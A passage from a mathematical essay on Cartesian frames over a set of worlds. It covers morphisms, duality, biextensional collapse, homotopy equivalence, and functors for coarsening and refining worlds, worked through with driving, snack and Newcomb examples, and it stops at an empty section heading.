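The left equality is the condition for (*g*₀, *h*₀), applied to the environment option *h*₁(*q*). The right equality is the condition for (*g*₁, *h*₁), applied to the agent option *g*₀(*a*).

For example, suppose a forecast rules out rain, so we delete the rainy column from the three-road frame. There is a morphism from the three-road frame to this dry frame that keeps every road and every remaining weather the same. Composing it with the inclusion gives a morphism from the two-road frame to the dry frame. For the seaside road in sun, the three expressions above all equal 7. If we compose it with the all-cloudy morphism instead, they all equal 5, because we are now comparing the seaside road under cloud with the highway in sun.

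The identity morphism on C consists of the identity functions on A and E, and the condition reduces to *a* · *e* = *a* · *e*. Composition of morphisms is associative because composition of functions is. So the frames over W and their morphisms form a category, Chu(W).

The initial object of this category is the frame 0, which has no agent options and one environment option. It has exactly one morphism to any frame C, because there is only one function from the empty set to A and only one from E to a one-element set. The condition on morphisms holds because 0 has no agent options for which it could fail. The terminal object is the frame ⊤, which has one agent option and no environment options. Any frame C has exactly one morphism to ⊤, for similar reasons. The agent of 0 is the weakest, and the agent of ⊤ is the strongest.

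### The dual frame

The dual of C, written C*, is the frame (E, A, ⋆), where *e* ⋆ *a* = *a* · *e*. The agent and the environment swap places, and the rows of the matrix become its columns. The dual of the two-road frame looks like this:

| | Seaside road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 1 | 5 |
| Cloudy | 5 | 5 |
| Sunny | 7 | 5 |

Swapping twice gives back exactly the frame we started with.

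Every morphism (*g*, *h*) from C to D gives a morphism (*h*, *g*) from D* to C*, and vice versa. The agent options of D* are F and those of C* are E, so *h* runs forwards, from D* to C*. The environment options of C* are A and those of D* are B, so *g* runs backwards, from C* to D*. The condition for (*h*, *g*) to be a morphism is the same equation as before with its two sides exchanged. Duality is therefore an isomorphism between Chu(W) and its opposite category.

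It follows that there are exactly two morphisms from the dual of the three-road frame to the dual of the two-road frame, and none in the other direction. In these duals the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment. Discovering the country road, which made the driver stronger, therefore makes the weather weaker, because its environment has one more option.

It's less clear what the dual means. Garrabrant suggests that if we read environment options as the agent's uncertainty, duality swaps choice with uncertainty, so "I could do X" trades places with "the world could have property Y". The agent's question "What will I do?" becomes "What game am I playing?" If we added probabilities, duality would swap a randomized strategy with a belief about what is likely. He admits that this may be a strange thing to do.

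### Options as morphisms

We used the elements of A and E to define morphisms, but we can also recover the elements from the morphisms. This requires the frame 1, a single row in which every world in W appears once, and its dual ⊥, a single column in which every world appears once.

A morphism from 1 to C has a forward function from a one-element set to A, which picks out an option *a*, and a backward function *h*, which sends each *e* in E to a world. The entry of 1 in the column *h*(*e*) is the world *h*(*e*), so the condition becomes *h*(*e*) = *a* · *e*. This means *h* must be the row of *a*, so there is exactly one morphism from 1 to C for each agent option of C. If W is {1, 5, 6, 7}, the backward function for the seaside road sends rainy to 1, cloudy to 5 and sunny to 7.

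A morphism from C to ⊥ works the same way, with the roles of agent and environment exchanged. Its backward function picks an environment option *e*, and the condition then forces its forward function to send each *a* to *a* · *e*. These values form the column of *e*. So there is exactly one morphism from C to ⊥ for each environment option of C. There are two morphisms from 1 to the two-road frame and three from that frame to ⊥.

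If we follow the morphism for *a* with the morphism for *e*, we get a morphism from 1 to ⊥. There is one such morphism for each world in W, and this one corresponds to *a* · *e*, so we can evaluate a pair of options by composing two morphisms.

This gives another explanation of why *g* and *h* run in opposite directions. An agent option *a* of C is an arrow from 1 to C. Following it with a morphism (*g*, *h*) from C to D gives an arrow from 1 to D, the one for *g*(*a*). An environment option *f* of D is an arrow from D to ⊥, and putting the morphism before it gives an arrow from C to ⊥, the one for *h*(*f*). The whole chain runs from 1 to C to D to ⊥. If we compose the first two arrows first, we get the world *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*. If we compose the last two first, we get *a* · *h*(*f*). Grouping makes no difference to composition in any category, so these worlds are equal, which is the condition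 in the definition of a morphism.

Garrabrant and colleagues use morphisms to ⊥ to define when one agent is part of another, such as a sales department within a corporation. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Equivalently, for every *e* in E, some morphism from C to D translates some *f* in F into *e*. The two-road driver is a subagent of the three-road driver, because the inclusion translates each weather into itself. She is not a subagent of the highway-only driver, because the only morphism to that frame translates every weather into "cloudy", so nothing translates into rain or sun. The highway-only driver is a subagent of the two-road driver, which shows that the subagent relation can hold in only one direction even when morphisms exist in both.

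## Biextensional equivalence and collapse

When every road except the highway closes, the driver's frame is the single row 5, 5, 5. It still has columns for rain, cloud and sun, but the weather no longer makes any difference, and a single cell containing 5 would describe her situation just as well. Rows can be redundant in the same way. Suppose the seaside road reopens, and the driver can join the highway at either of two junctions, which she likes equally:

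| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway, north junction | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highway, south junction | 5 | 5 | 5 |

We want to treat this two-junction frame as describing the same choice as the two-road frame, but isomorphism is too strict for that. A morphism (*g*, *h*) is an isomorphism exactly when *g* and *h* are both one-to-one correspondences, so isomorphic frames have the same matrix apart from the labels and the order of the rows and columns. One of these frames has three agent options and the other has two, so they aren't isomorphic, even though the extra option never changes the result. Garrabrant and colleagues say of identical rows that "as far as the agent is concerned, they are the same act". They therefore use a looser relation that ignores duplicates.

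### Merging the duplicates

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame. Two agent options *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equivalent, written *a*₀ ~ *a*₁, if *a*₀ · *e* = *a*₁ · *e* for every *e* in E. Similarly, *e*₀ ~ *e*₁ if *a* · *e*₀ = *a* · *e*₁ for every *a* in A. In the matrix, equivalent options appear as identical rows or columns.

Write *â* for the class of all agent options equivalent to *a*, and Â for the set of these classes. Define *ê* and Ê in the same way for the environment. The biextensional collapse of C is the frame Ĉ = (Â, Ê, ·), where

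*â* · *ê* = *a* · *e*.

This definition uses one member of each class, so we have to check that the result doesn't depend on which members we choose. Suppose *a*₀ ~ *a*₁ and *e*₀ ~ *e*₁. Then *a*₀ · *e*₀ = *a*₁ · *e*₀ because rows *a*₀ and *a*₁ are identical, and *a*₁ · *e*₀ = *a*₁ · *e*₁ because columns *e*₀ and *e*₁ are identical. So *a*₀ · *e*₀ and *a*₁ · *e*₁ are the same world.

A frame is biextensional if it has no two identical rows and no two identical columns. The collapse always has this property, because merging identical rows can't make distinct columns identical. If two columns differ, they differ in some row *a*, and the merged row *â* still contains both entries. Likewise, merging identical columns can't make distinct rows identical, so we can merge either side first and get the same result.

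Garrabrant's example is a pair of 3 × 3 frames, with four different worlds *w*₀ to *w*₃. This is the first:

| | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | *e*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₁ |
| *a*₂ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ | *w*₃ |
| *a*₃ | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₁ |

And this is the second:

| | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ | *w*₂ |
| *b*₂ | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₀ |
| *b*₃ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ | *w*₂ |

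They aren't isomorphic, since *w*₂ appears once in the first frame and four times in the second, and reordering can't change that. In the first frame, rows *a*₁ and *a*₃ are identical, and so are columns *e*₂ and *e*₃. Merging them leaves the rows *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂, *w*₃. In the second, we merge *b*₁ with *b*₃ and *f*₁ with *f*₃, which leaves the rows *w*₂, *w*₃ and *w*₀, *w*₁. If we swap these two rows, both frames have the same collapse:

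| | | |
|---|---|---|
| | *w*₀ | *w*₁ |
| | *w*₂ | *w*₃ |

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic. The two 3 × 3 frames are equivalent in this sense, and so are the two-junction frame and the two-road frame.

A frame can contain repeated worlds and still be biextensional. The umbrella frame with four options contains every world twice, but no two of its rows are identical, and neither are any two of its columns. A frame with five environment options and no agent options collapses to 0, because there are no rows in which its columns could differ.

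Collapse preserves the features of a frame that depend only on which worlds result from which options. The image stays the same, and the agent can guarantee the same sets of worlds and, in Garrabrant's sense, observe the same facts. Equivalent frames are also subagents of each other. Two agents that can guarantee the same sets of worlds may still have frames that aren't equivalent, as the two-road driver and the highway-only driver do.

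### Homotopic morphisms

A second definition of the same relation uses only morphisms, not rows or columns. Garrabrant prefers this definition for proofs and the collapse for working with matrices.

Let (*g*₀, *h*₀) and (*g*₁, *h*₁) be two morphisms from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆). They are homotopic if the mixed pair (*g*₀, *h*₁) is also a morphism, which means that for every *a* in A and *f* in F,

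*g*₀(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *a* · *h*₁(*f*).

Each morphism has a combined game, in which the agent chooses from A and the environment chooses from F. The left side of this equation is an entry in the combined game of the first morphism, and the right side is the corresponding entry for the second. So two morphisms are homotopic exactly when their combined games are the same matrix. Homotopy is therefore an equivalence relation, and we could have used the other mixed pair, (*g*₁, *h*₀), instead.

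The inclusion and the all-cloudy morphism, for example, aren't homotopic, because only the second has a combined game full of 5s.

For a smaller example, take the frame

| | *e*₀ | *e*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₀ |
| *a*₁ | *w*₀ | *w*₁ |

This is the coin-matching game from earlier, with *w*₁ for a win and *w*₀ for a loss. It has exactly two morphisms to itself, the identity and the one that exchanges heads and tails for both players. Exchanging the labels on both coins keeps matching coins matched, but exchanging them on only one coin turns every win into a loss. A pair that takes *g* from one morphism and *h* from the other is therefore not a morphism. For example, when *g* is the identity and *h* swaps the columns, *g*(*a*₀) · *e*₀ is *w*₁ but *a*₀ · *h*(*e*₀) is *w*₀. So the two morphisms aren't homotopic.

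Collapse merges options only when the choice between them makes no difference, so the rows for heads and tails stay separate even though they play symmetrical roles. An agent who could only show heads would be in a different game, because she could no longer choose which of the other player's coins she beats.

Composition respects homotopy. Suppose (*g*, *h*) and (*g*′, *h*′) are homotopic morphisms from C to D, and (*j*, *k*) and (*j*′, *k*′) are homotopic morphisms from D to a third frame K = (P, Q, •). For every *a* in A and *q* in Q,

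*j*(*g*(*a*)) • *q* = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *k*′(*q*) = *a* · *h*′(*k*′(*q*)).

The equalities hold because (*j*, *k*′) and (*g*, *h*′) are morphisms. Together they show that the mixed pair of the two composites is a morphism, so the composites are homotopic too.

Homotopy equivalence is weaker than isomorphism. Two frames C and D are homotopy equivalent if some morphism from C to D and some morphism back have composites that are homotopic to identities, whether we start the round trip at C or at D. An isomorphism would require both composites to equal the identity. The name comes from topology, where two maps are homotopic if one can be continuously deformed into the other, and a disc is homotopy equivalent to a point because we can shrink it to one. Nothing in a frame is literally continuous, but Garrabrant and colleagues think of the mixed pair as a sort of continuous deformation between two homotopic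 morphisms.

Two frames can have morphisms in both directions without being biextensionally equivalent. The two-road frame has a morphism to the highway-only frame and one back, but their composite puts the driver on the highway whatever she chose. The composite's combined game therefore contains only 5s, while the identity's is the two-road frame itself, so the composite isn't homotopic to the identity.

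### Why the two definitions agree

The theorem is that C and D are homotopy equivalent exactly when Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic. The proof has three parts.

We first show that every frame C is homotopy equivalent to its collapse Ĉ. We pick one representative from each class of agent options and each class of environment options, which may require the axiom of choice if there are infinitely many classes. We define a morphism (*g*, *h*) from C to Ĉ, where *g* sends each agent option to its class and *h* sends each class of environment options to its representative. We also define a morphism (*j*, *k*) from Ĉ to C, where *j* sends each class of agent options to its representative and *k* sends each environment option to its class. Both pairs are morphisms because replacing an option with an equivalent one never changes the resulting world.

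If we start at Ĉ, go to C and return, each class goes to its representative and then back to itself. This composite is the identity. If we start at C, the composite is (*j* ∘ *g*, *h* ∘ *k*), which sends every option to the representative of its class. It needn't be the identity, but it is homotopic to it, because *j*(*g*(*a*)) ~ *a* and therefore

*j*(*g*(*a*)) · *e* = *a* · *e*

for every *a* and *e*. This says that the mixed pair of *j* ∘ *g* and the identity on E is a morphism, as the definition of homotopic requires.

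Suppose that C and D are biextensional and homotopy equivalent, through a morphism (*g*, *h*) from C to D and a morphism (*j*, *k*) from D to C. The composite (*j* ∘ *g*, *h* ∘ *k*) is homotopic to the identity on C, so by the equation above, *j*(*g*(*a*)) and *a* have identical rows. C has no duplicate rows, so *j*(*g*(*a*)) = *a*. The other mixed pair gives *a* · *h*(*k*(*e*)) = *a* · *e* for every *a*, and C has no duplicate columns, so *h*(*k*(*e*)) = *e*. The same argument for D shows that *g* ∘ *j* and *k* ∘ *h* are identities. So *g* and *h* are one-to-one correspondences, and the frames are isomorphic.

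Homotopy equivalence is transitive, because if we go from one frame to a second, on to a third, and then back the same way, the inner pair of morphisms cancels up to homotopy, and then the outer pair does. Suppose C and D are homotopy equivalent. Each frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse, so by transitivity Ĉ and D̂ are homotopy equivalent. Since both are biextensional, they are isomorphic. Conversely, if Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic, then C is homotopy equivalent to Ĉ, Ĉ to D̂, and D̂ to D, so C and D are homotopy equivalent.

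It also follows that every class of equivalent frames contains exactly one biextensional frame, up to isomorphism.

### Collapsing morphisms

We can collapse morphisms as well as frames. Let (*g*, *h*) be a morphism from C to D, and suppose *a* ~ *a*′ in C. For every *f* in F,

*g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *a* · *h*(*f*) = *a*′ · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*′) ⋆ *f*,

so *g*(*a*) ~ *g*(*a*′). Abramsky (2009), in *Big Toy Models*, gives this short proof. It means that a morphism never sends duplicates to options that differ, so *g* defines a function from the classes of A to the classes of B. By duality, *h* defines a function from the classes of F to the classes of E. These two functions form a morphism from Ĉ to D̂, which is the collapse of (*g*, *h*). Identities collapse to identities and composites collapse to composites, so collapse is a functor from Chu(W) to the category of biextensional frames.

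Two morphisms from C to D are homotopic exactly when they have the same collapse. If they are homotopic, their combined games agree, so *g*₀(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *g*₁(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every *a* and *f*. Then *g*₀(*a*) is equivalent to *g*₁(*a*), and likewise *h*₀(*f*) to *h*₁(*f*), so the collapsed functions are equal. Conversely, if the collapsed functions are equal, *g*₀(*a*) and *g*₁(*a*) have identical rows for every *a*, so the combined games agree.

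A morphism from the first 3 × 3 frame to the second must send *a*₁ and *a*₃ to *b*₂, but it can send *a*₂ to *b*₁ or *b*₃. In the reverse direction, it must send *f*₁ and *f*₃ to *e*₁, but it can send *f*₂ to *e*₂ or *e*₃. The four possible morphisms differ only in which duplicates they use. They are all homotopic and collapse to the same isomorphism.

Every morphism between the collapses also comes from a morphism between the original frames, which we can construct by choosing representatives. So if we identify homotopic morphisms, the resulting category is equivalent to the category of biextensional frames. The slides *A Chu-like Extension of Topological Spaces* make the same observation about Chu spaces in general, where identifying pairs of functions with the same "diagonal" (another name for the combined game) is equivalent to restricting to biextensional objects.

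### Is there a canonical map to the collapse?

A reader of Garrabrant's posts asked whether collapse has a universal property, which would make Ĉ roughly the best biextensional approximation to C. There would be a morphism from C to Ĉ through which every morphism from C to a biextensional frame factors uniquely, or the same with all the arrows reversed. The reader's difficulty was that in either direction, one of the two functions that make up the morphism between C and Ĉ seems to go the wrong way.

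In the proof above, we chose representatives for the columns to go from C to Ĉ, and representatives for the rows to go back. These choices can't always be made canonically. For example, suppose a frame has one row and two identical columns, both containing *w*. A morphism from this frame to its one-cell collapse has to pick one of the two columns. Swapping the columns is a morphism from the frame to itself, and collapse turns it into the identity, so a canonical choice would have to stay the same under the swap. Neither column does, because the swap exchanges them.

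In the discussion, the reader guessed that merging rows and merging columns are opposite kinds of construction. The thread ended without a proof, but the guess is correct. If we merge only the rows, the canonical morphism from C to the merged frame sends each agent option to its class and leaves the environment alone. Any morphism from C to a frame without duplicate rows sends equivalent options to the same option, so it factors through the merged frame in exactly one way. This makes the construction a reflection. If we merge only the columns, the canonical morphism runs from the merged frame to C, because a morphism's function on environments goes in the opposite direction to the morphism itself. Any morphism to C from a frame without duplicate columns factors through the merged frame in exactly one way, so this construction is a coreflection.

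We can therefore connect a frame C to its collapse Ĉ without any choices, but only through the frame with merged rows, which receives one arrow from C and another from Ĉ. When C has no duplicate columns, the arrow from Ĉ is an isomorphism, and collapse does have the universal property. Abramsky covers this case.

Barr had proved both halves long before the discussion, in *The Separated Extensional Chu Category*, where the two sides of the frame can be objects such as groups or vector spaces instead of plain sets. He also shows, under a mild assumption, that merging on one side never undoes merging on the other. In his setting, however, the order of merging sometimes matters. His counterexample uses Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length and no missing limits. Both sides consist of the infinite sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum. Here the construction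 that corresponds to merging also adds limits, so whichever side is merged first becomes a larger space and the other side then stays the same, which makes the two orders give different results. This can't happen for frames over a set of worlds.

A frame built from biextensional frames may still need collapsing. *Topological *-autonomous categories, revisited* (2016) points out that, for abelian groups, the tensor of two objects without duplicates can have duplicates on one side.

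These sources all use "biextensional" in the same sense, but they differ on "extensional". Barr and Abramsky call a Chu space "separated" if it has no duplicate rows and "extensional" if it has no duplicate columns. In *Structure from sorts, properties, and composition* (2011), Pratt also uses "extensional" to mean no duplicate columns, by analogy with topological spaces. But in *The Duality of Time and Information in Concurrency and Branching Time* (2018), he uses "extensional" to mean no duplicate rows and calls a Chu space without duplicate columns "normal".

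### Thinking about red or green

Garrabrant values this equivalence mainly because it lets us be less realist about options than about worlds. We don't have to decide how many options an agent "really" has, only which differences between worlds its choices can make.

His example is an agent with two unrelated choices. She thinks about green or about red, and she stays at home or goes for a walk. The environment either is safe or has bears. The table shows two frames for this situation, one whose worlds specify what she is thinking about and one whose worlds don't.

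| | Safe (thought recorded) | Bears (thought recorded) | Safe (thought ignored) | Bears (thought ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, home | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*₈ | *w*₉ |
| Green, walk | *w*₂ | *w*₃ | *w*₁₀ | *w*₁₁ |
| Red, home | *w*₄ | *w*₅ | *w*₈ | *w*₉ |
| Red, walk | *w*₆ | *w*₇ | *w*₁₀ | *w*₁₁ |

The frame that ignores her thoughts collapses to two rows, one for staying at home and one for walking. The frame that records them has no duplicate rows and keeps all four. The two frames aren't biextensionally equivalent, since they have no worlds in common. If we care which colour she thinks about, we can record it in the worlds, as we record the bears. We don't need any fact beyond the worlds to make thinking of red a separate option.

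I find this persuasive as a rule for building frames. Anyone who claims that two options differ has to say what would be different in the world, and whatever they say can go into W. Physicists already reason this way. Abramsky represents a quantum system by a Chu space with a row for each nonzero state vector and a column for each yes-or-no question. Each entry is the probability that the answer is yes. Two vectors have identical rows exactly when one is a multiple of the other, so collapse merges the rows of all nonzero multiples of a vector into one. Physicists call each merged row a pure state, and treat the choice between multiples as a matter of notation.

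But whether two rows are duplicates depends on the columns as well as on the worlds. Suppose the driver distinguishes between "take the highway" and "take the highway, but turn back if it snows". With columns only for rain, cloud and sun, these two plans have the same row, so collapse merges them, even though they lead to different outcomes in snow. If we then add a column for snow, the collapsed frame has only one row for both plans, and we can't tell which outcome to enter in the new cell. Coarsening the worlds, by contrast, can turn different rows into duplicates.

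### Adding probabilities after a collapse

Suppose a frame comes with probabilities for its environment options that don't depend on what the agent does. If we merge identical columns and give the merged column the sum of their probabilities, the expected utility of every row stays the same, because the identical columns gave the same world in each row. We lose only the information about how that sum was divided among the duplicates.

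Putting probabilities on a frame after collapsing it is riskier, particularly if we have no information and treat all options as equally likely. Here are the probabilities of the four worlds in Garrabrant's 3 × 3 example if both sides pick uniformly at random:

| World | First frame | Second frame | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₀ | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| *w*₁ | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| *w*₂ | 1/9 | 4/9 | 1/4 |
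| *w*₃ | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/4 |

The three frames are equivalent, but *w*₁ is four times as likely in the first as in the second. This can be taken as an argument against collapsing or against counting options. I lean towards the second, since adding a junction to the highway shouldn't make the driver more likely to take it. Still, anyone who wants to use the number of duplicates as information has to keep them. Mathematicians sometimes do keep duplicates. *Intensional Double Glueing, Biextensional Collapse, and the Chu Construction* (2003) relates all Chu spaces to one construction and the biextensional ones to another.

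A different problem arises if the probability of a column depends on the agent's option, as many people believe it does in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent can take both boxes on impulse or after long deliberation. If the entries are sums of money, the two rows are identical, with $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. Now suppose the predictor is good at foreseeing deliberation and bad at foreseeing impulses, so the box is full with probability 0.5 if she acts on impulse and 0.01 if she deliberates. Her expected winnings, conditional on each option, are $501,000 and $11,000. Collapse would merge the two options, even though someone who evaluates acts by conditional expectation would regard them as very different.

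A causal decision theorist would object that deliberating doesn't affect what is already in the box, so the two rows are equally good. Another reply, using Garrabrant's approach, is to let the worlds record whether she deliberated. The rows then differ, so collapse does not merge them. But this works only if whoever builds the frame knows, before collapsing it, which features of her options the probabilities will depend on.

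## Changing the set of possible worlds

To include whether the agent deliberated in the description of each world, we have to replace W with a more detailed set. Morphisms and biextensional equivalence only relate frames over the same W, so we can't use them to compare the original frame with the new one. We need a way to carry frames from one set of worlds to another, which is much easier when the new set is less detailed than when it is more detailed.

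### Replacing every entry

Let *p* be a function from W to another set of worlds V. For any frame C = (A, E, ·) over W, let *p*°(C) be the frame over V with the same A and E, where *a* and *e* produce the world *p*(*a* · *e*). We get its matrix by replacing each entry *w* in the matrix of C with *p*(*w*).

If (*g*, *h*) is a morphism from C to D, then *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* and *a* · *h*(*f*) are the same world in W, so *p* sends them to the same world in V. The pair (*g*, *h*) is therefore also a morphism from *p*°(C) to *p*°(D), and *p*° is a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V).

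If every world in V is *p*(*w*) for at least one *w* in W, Garrabrant and colleagues call V a coarse version of W, and W a refined version of V. They picture W as a plane divided into neighbourhoods, each of which becomes a single world in V. Woolly mammoths exist in the coarse world if they exist in every world of its neighbourhood. If they exist in only some of those worlds, the coarse world doesn't specify whether they exist.

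Their example is an agent who either asks for chocolate or doesn't. She gets chocolate if she asks and there is some, and otherwise she gets whatever fruit there is.

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

This frame has no duplicate rows or columns. Now let V = {2, 3} be levels of enjoyment, and let *p* send both fruits to 2 and chocolate to 3:

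| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit no longer makes a difference, so the columns form two identical pairs. The collapse has only four cells:

| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

### What survives coarsening

Applying *p* keeps equivalent frames equivalent, because homotopy equivalence consists of equations between entries and *p* preserves equations. We can therefore merge duplicates before coarsening without changing the final collapse, although we may have to merge again afterwards.

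Coarsening the set of worlds can make inequivalent frames equivalent. Take two one-cell frames, one containing "orange" and the other "apple". There is no morphism between them, because the only possible pair of functions would require the two worlds to be equal. If coarsening sends both worlds to 2, each frame becomes a single cell containing 2, and the same pair of functions is an isomorphism.

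The all-cloudy morphism between the driver's frames appears in the same way, once *p* removes the information about which road she took. So before concluding from a morphism that one agent is at least as strong as another, it's worth checking whether the morphism still exists under a more detailed description.

Coarsening doesn't change what an agent can guarantee, as long as we can state the property in both descriptions. Let T be a set of coarse worlds, and let S be the set of all refined worlds that *p* sends into T. A row lies entirely within S exactly when its coarse version lies entirely within T.

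However, what an agent can observe may change. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post of the 2020 series, an AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or answer without thinking. It can also waste energy and then give an answer that doesn't depend on the number.

| | Number is prime | Number isn't prime |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
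| Work it out, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

Each world also records whether the number is prime. If we ignore heat, the rows contain all four combinations of right and wrong, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime. If we include heat, it can't, because observing would require an option that matches "say 'prime' without thinking" for primes and "say 'not prime' without thinking" for other numbers. That option would have to be right and cool in both columns, and no row is.

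If an agent can observe something in the refined description, it can also observe it in the coarse one, provided the coarse worlds determine whether it holds. The converse can fail because observing requires a conditional policy to produce exactly the same worlds as the unconditional policies it imitates. A real agent that follows a conditional policy differs internally from one that doesn't, so it counts as observing something only if the worlds omit that difference.

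### Adding detail

Suppose we want to turn the collapsed snack frame back into a frame over fruits and chocolate. The world 3 can only mean chocolate, but 2 could mean an orange or an apple. We could pick a function *q* from V to W that sends 2 to "orange" and 3 to "chocolate", and then apply *q*°. The resulting frame would contain no apples. Sending 2 to "apple" would eliminate the oranges instead, and the choice between the two is arbitrary.

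Garrabrant's solution is to let the environment choose the function. This takes a frame over W whose agent options are the worlds of V:

| | 2 means orange | 2 means apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | orange | apple |
| 3 | chocolate | chocolate |

In general, let C = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W whose agent is V. The functor C° from Chu(V) to Chu(W) sends a frame (B, F, ⋆) to (B, F × E, ⋄), where

*b* ⋄ (*f*, *e*) = (*b* ⋆ *f*) · *e*.

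The options *b* and *f* produce a coarse world, and the environment's extra option *e* fills in the missing detail. On a morphism (*g*, *h*), the functor keeps *g* and replaces *h* with the function that sends (*f*, *e*) to (*h*(*f*), *e*).

Applying this to the collapsed snack frame recovers the original snack frame, which has four columns, one for each combination of what is available and what 2 means. "Fruit only" becomes two columns, one with an orange in both rows and one with an apple in both rows. "Fruit and chocolate" also becomes two columns, one with chocolate above an orange and one with chocolate above an apple.

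The method works well here because the environment already determined the fruit in the original frame. Suppose instead that the agent picks an orange or an apple, so that her frame is a single column with two rows. Coarsening and collapsing turn it into a single cell containing 2. Refining then gives a single row containing an orange and an apple. The environment now determines which fruit the agent gets, although she could choose it in the original frame.

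We could give her the choice by swapping agent and environment before refining and swapping them back afterwards. But then she would also choose the fruit in the original snack example, where she shouldn't. The coarse frame contains no information about who settles the details it leaves out.

Refining a frame and then coarsening it does give back the original frame, up to biextensional equivalence. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves this for the case where E contains every function that picks one refined world from each neighbourhood. Each column of the original frame then appears once for every such function, and biextensional collapse merges the copies.

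The same construction gives another definition of subagents. Let D be the three-road frame, and suppose the driver now has a navigator. The driver chooses between the coast and going inland, and the navigator chooses the inland road. We can describe how they settle on a road with a frame Z whose "worlds" are D's agent options:

| | Navigator prefers highway | Navigator prefers country road |
|---|---|---|
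| Coast | seaside road | seaside road |
| Inland | highway | country road |

D°(Z) is the driver's own frame, whose environment includes both the navigator and the weather. It has two rows and six columns. Going inland gives her 5 in every weather if the navigator prefers the highway, and 6 if the navigator prefers the country road. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a subagent of D exactly when C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z) for some frame Z over D's agent options.

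### Savage's small worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues connect these functors to a problem that Savage raised about his own theory. People make decisions using a "small world", a coarse description with states, acts and outcomes they can keep track of. The larger world contains distinctions they haven't drawn and may lack the concepts to draw. The problem is what guarantees that the best act in the small world is also the best in the large one. The decision theorist James Joyce approached it in 1999 by studying how to refine decision problems, and Garrabrant and colleagues expect frames to help with this.

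The snack example shows how the guarantee can fail. In the coarse frame, asking for chocolate is never worse than not asking, and it's better when there is chocolate. But suppose the 2 for fruit was an average. The agent values an apple at 4 and an orange at 0, and she assumed that they were equally likely. These are the values in the refined frame:

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
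|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If nine out of ten shops that sell chocolate also sell apples, and the tenth sells oranges, then not asking is worth 3.6 on average in these shops and asking is worth only 3, so the act that came out best in the small world is the wrong one.

This can't happen if she values all the worlds in each neighbourhood equally and assigns the same probabilities to the columns in both descriptions. Each act then has the same value in every column before and after coarsening. But to check that condition she needs the refined description, which she doesn't have. The functors specify exactly how the two tables are related, which makes it easier to state what a guarantee would require. They don't provide the guarantee, since frames contain neither preferences nor probabilities.

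### Is W the world?

A reader of Garrabrant's opening post raised an objection from physics. Reversible microscopic laws never lead from two different complete states to the same complete state. So if W contains complete states of the universe at dusk, every cell of the matrix contains a different world in the earlier frame, which combines states of the agent's body at dawn with states of everything else. The frame then only records what the two sides chose, which the reader called boring. A frame is interesting only if some different pairs of options produce the same world, so W has to be coarser than the microphysical description. If the worlds are whole histories, the argument doesn't need reversibility, since histories that differ at dawn are already different.

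The objection is correct. If no world appears twice in a frame and the environment has at least one option, an agent with more than one option can observe only what is already settled throughout the frame. Suppose the agent can observe S and has two different options, *a*₀ and *a*₁. Some option *a*₂ must then match *a*₀ inside S and *a*₁ outside it. Since no world repeats, *a*₂ can match *a*₀ in a column only if it is *a*₀, and *a*₁ only if it is *a*₁. It can't be both, so its row lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Because S is observable, the agent can't change whether it holds in any given column, so the whole matrix also lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

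Garrabrant's definition allows this case but doesn't require it. The later post *Boundaries vs Frames* uses "frame" to mean a division of a state space into an independent inside and outside, which is close to the case the reader found boring.

Every frame is a coarsening of one whose cells are all different. Given a frame (A, E, ·) over W, we can use the pairs (*a*, *e*) as worlds and let each pair evaluate to itself. The original evaluation map is then a function from these pairs to W, and its functor sends the new frame to the original one. So the interesting structure of a frame comes from which pairs the evaluation map sends to the same world.

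This makes Garrabrant's name for W, "the world", misleading. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* also calls W and V "world models", which is more accurate. The same point weakens the suggestion that we can be less realist about options than about worlds, because two options are different if they lead to different worlds, and which worlds are different depends on the description we chose.

Even if W is tailored to one agent, putting several frames on it lets us compare them. For example, we can ask whether a goalkeeper is a subagent of a football team only if their frames share a set of worlds. If each frame has its own set, we first have to find a set to which we can carry both frames, and the comparison may depend on which one we use.

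### Armstrong's generalised models

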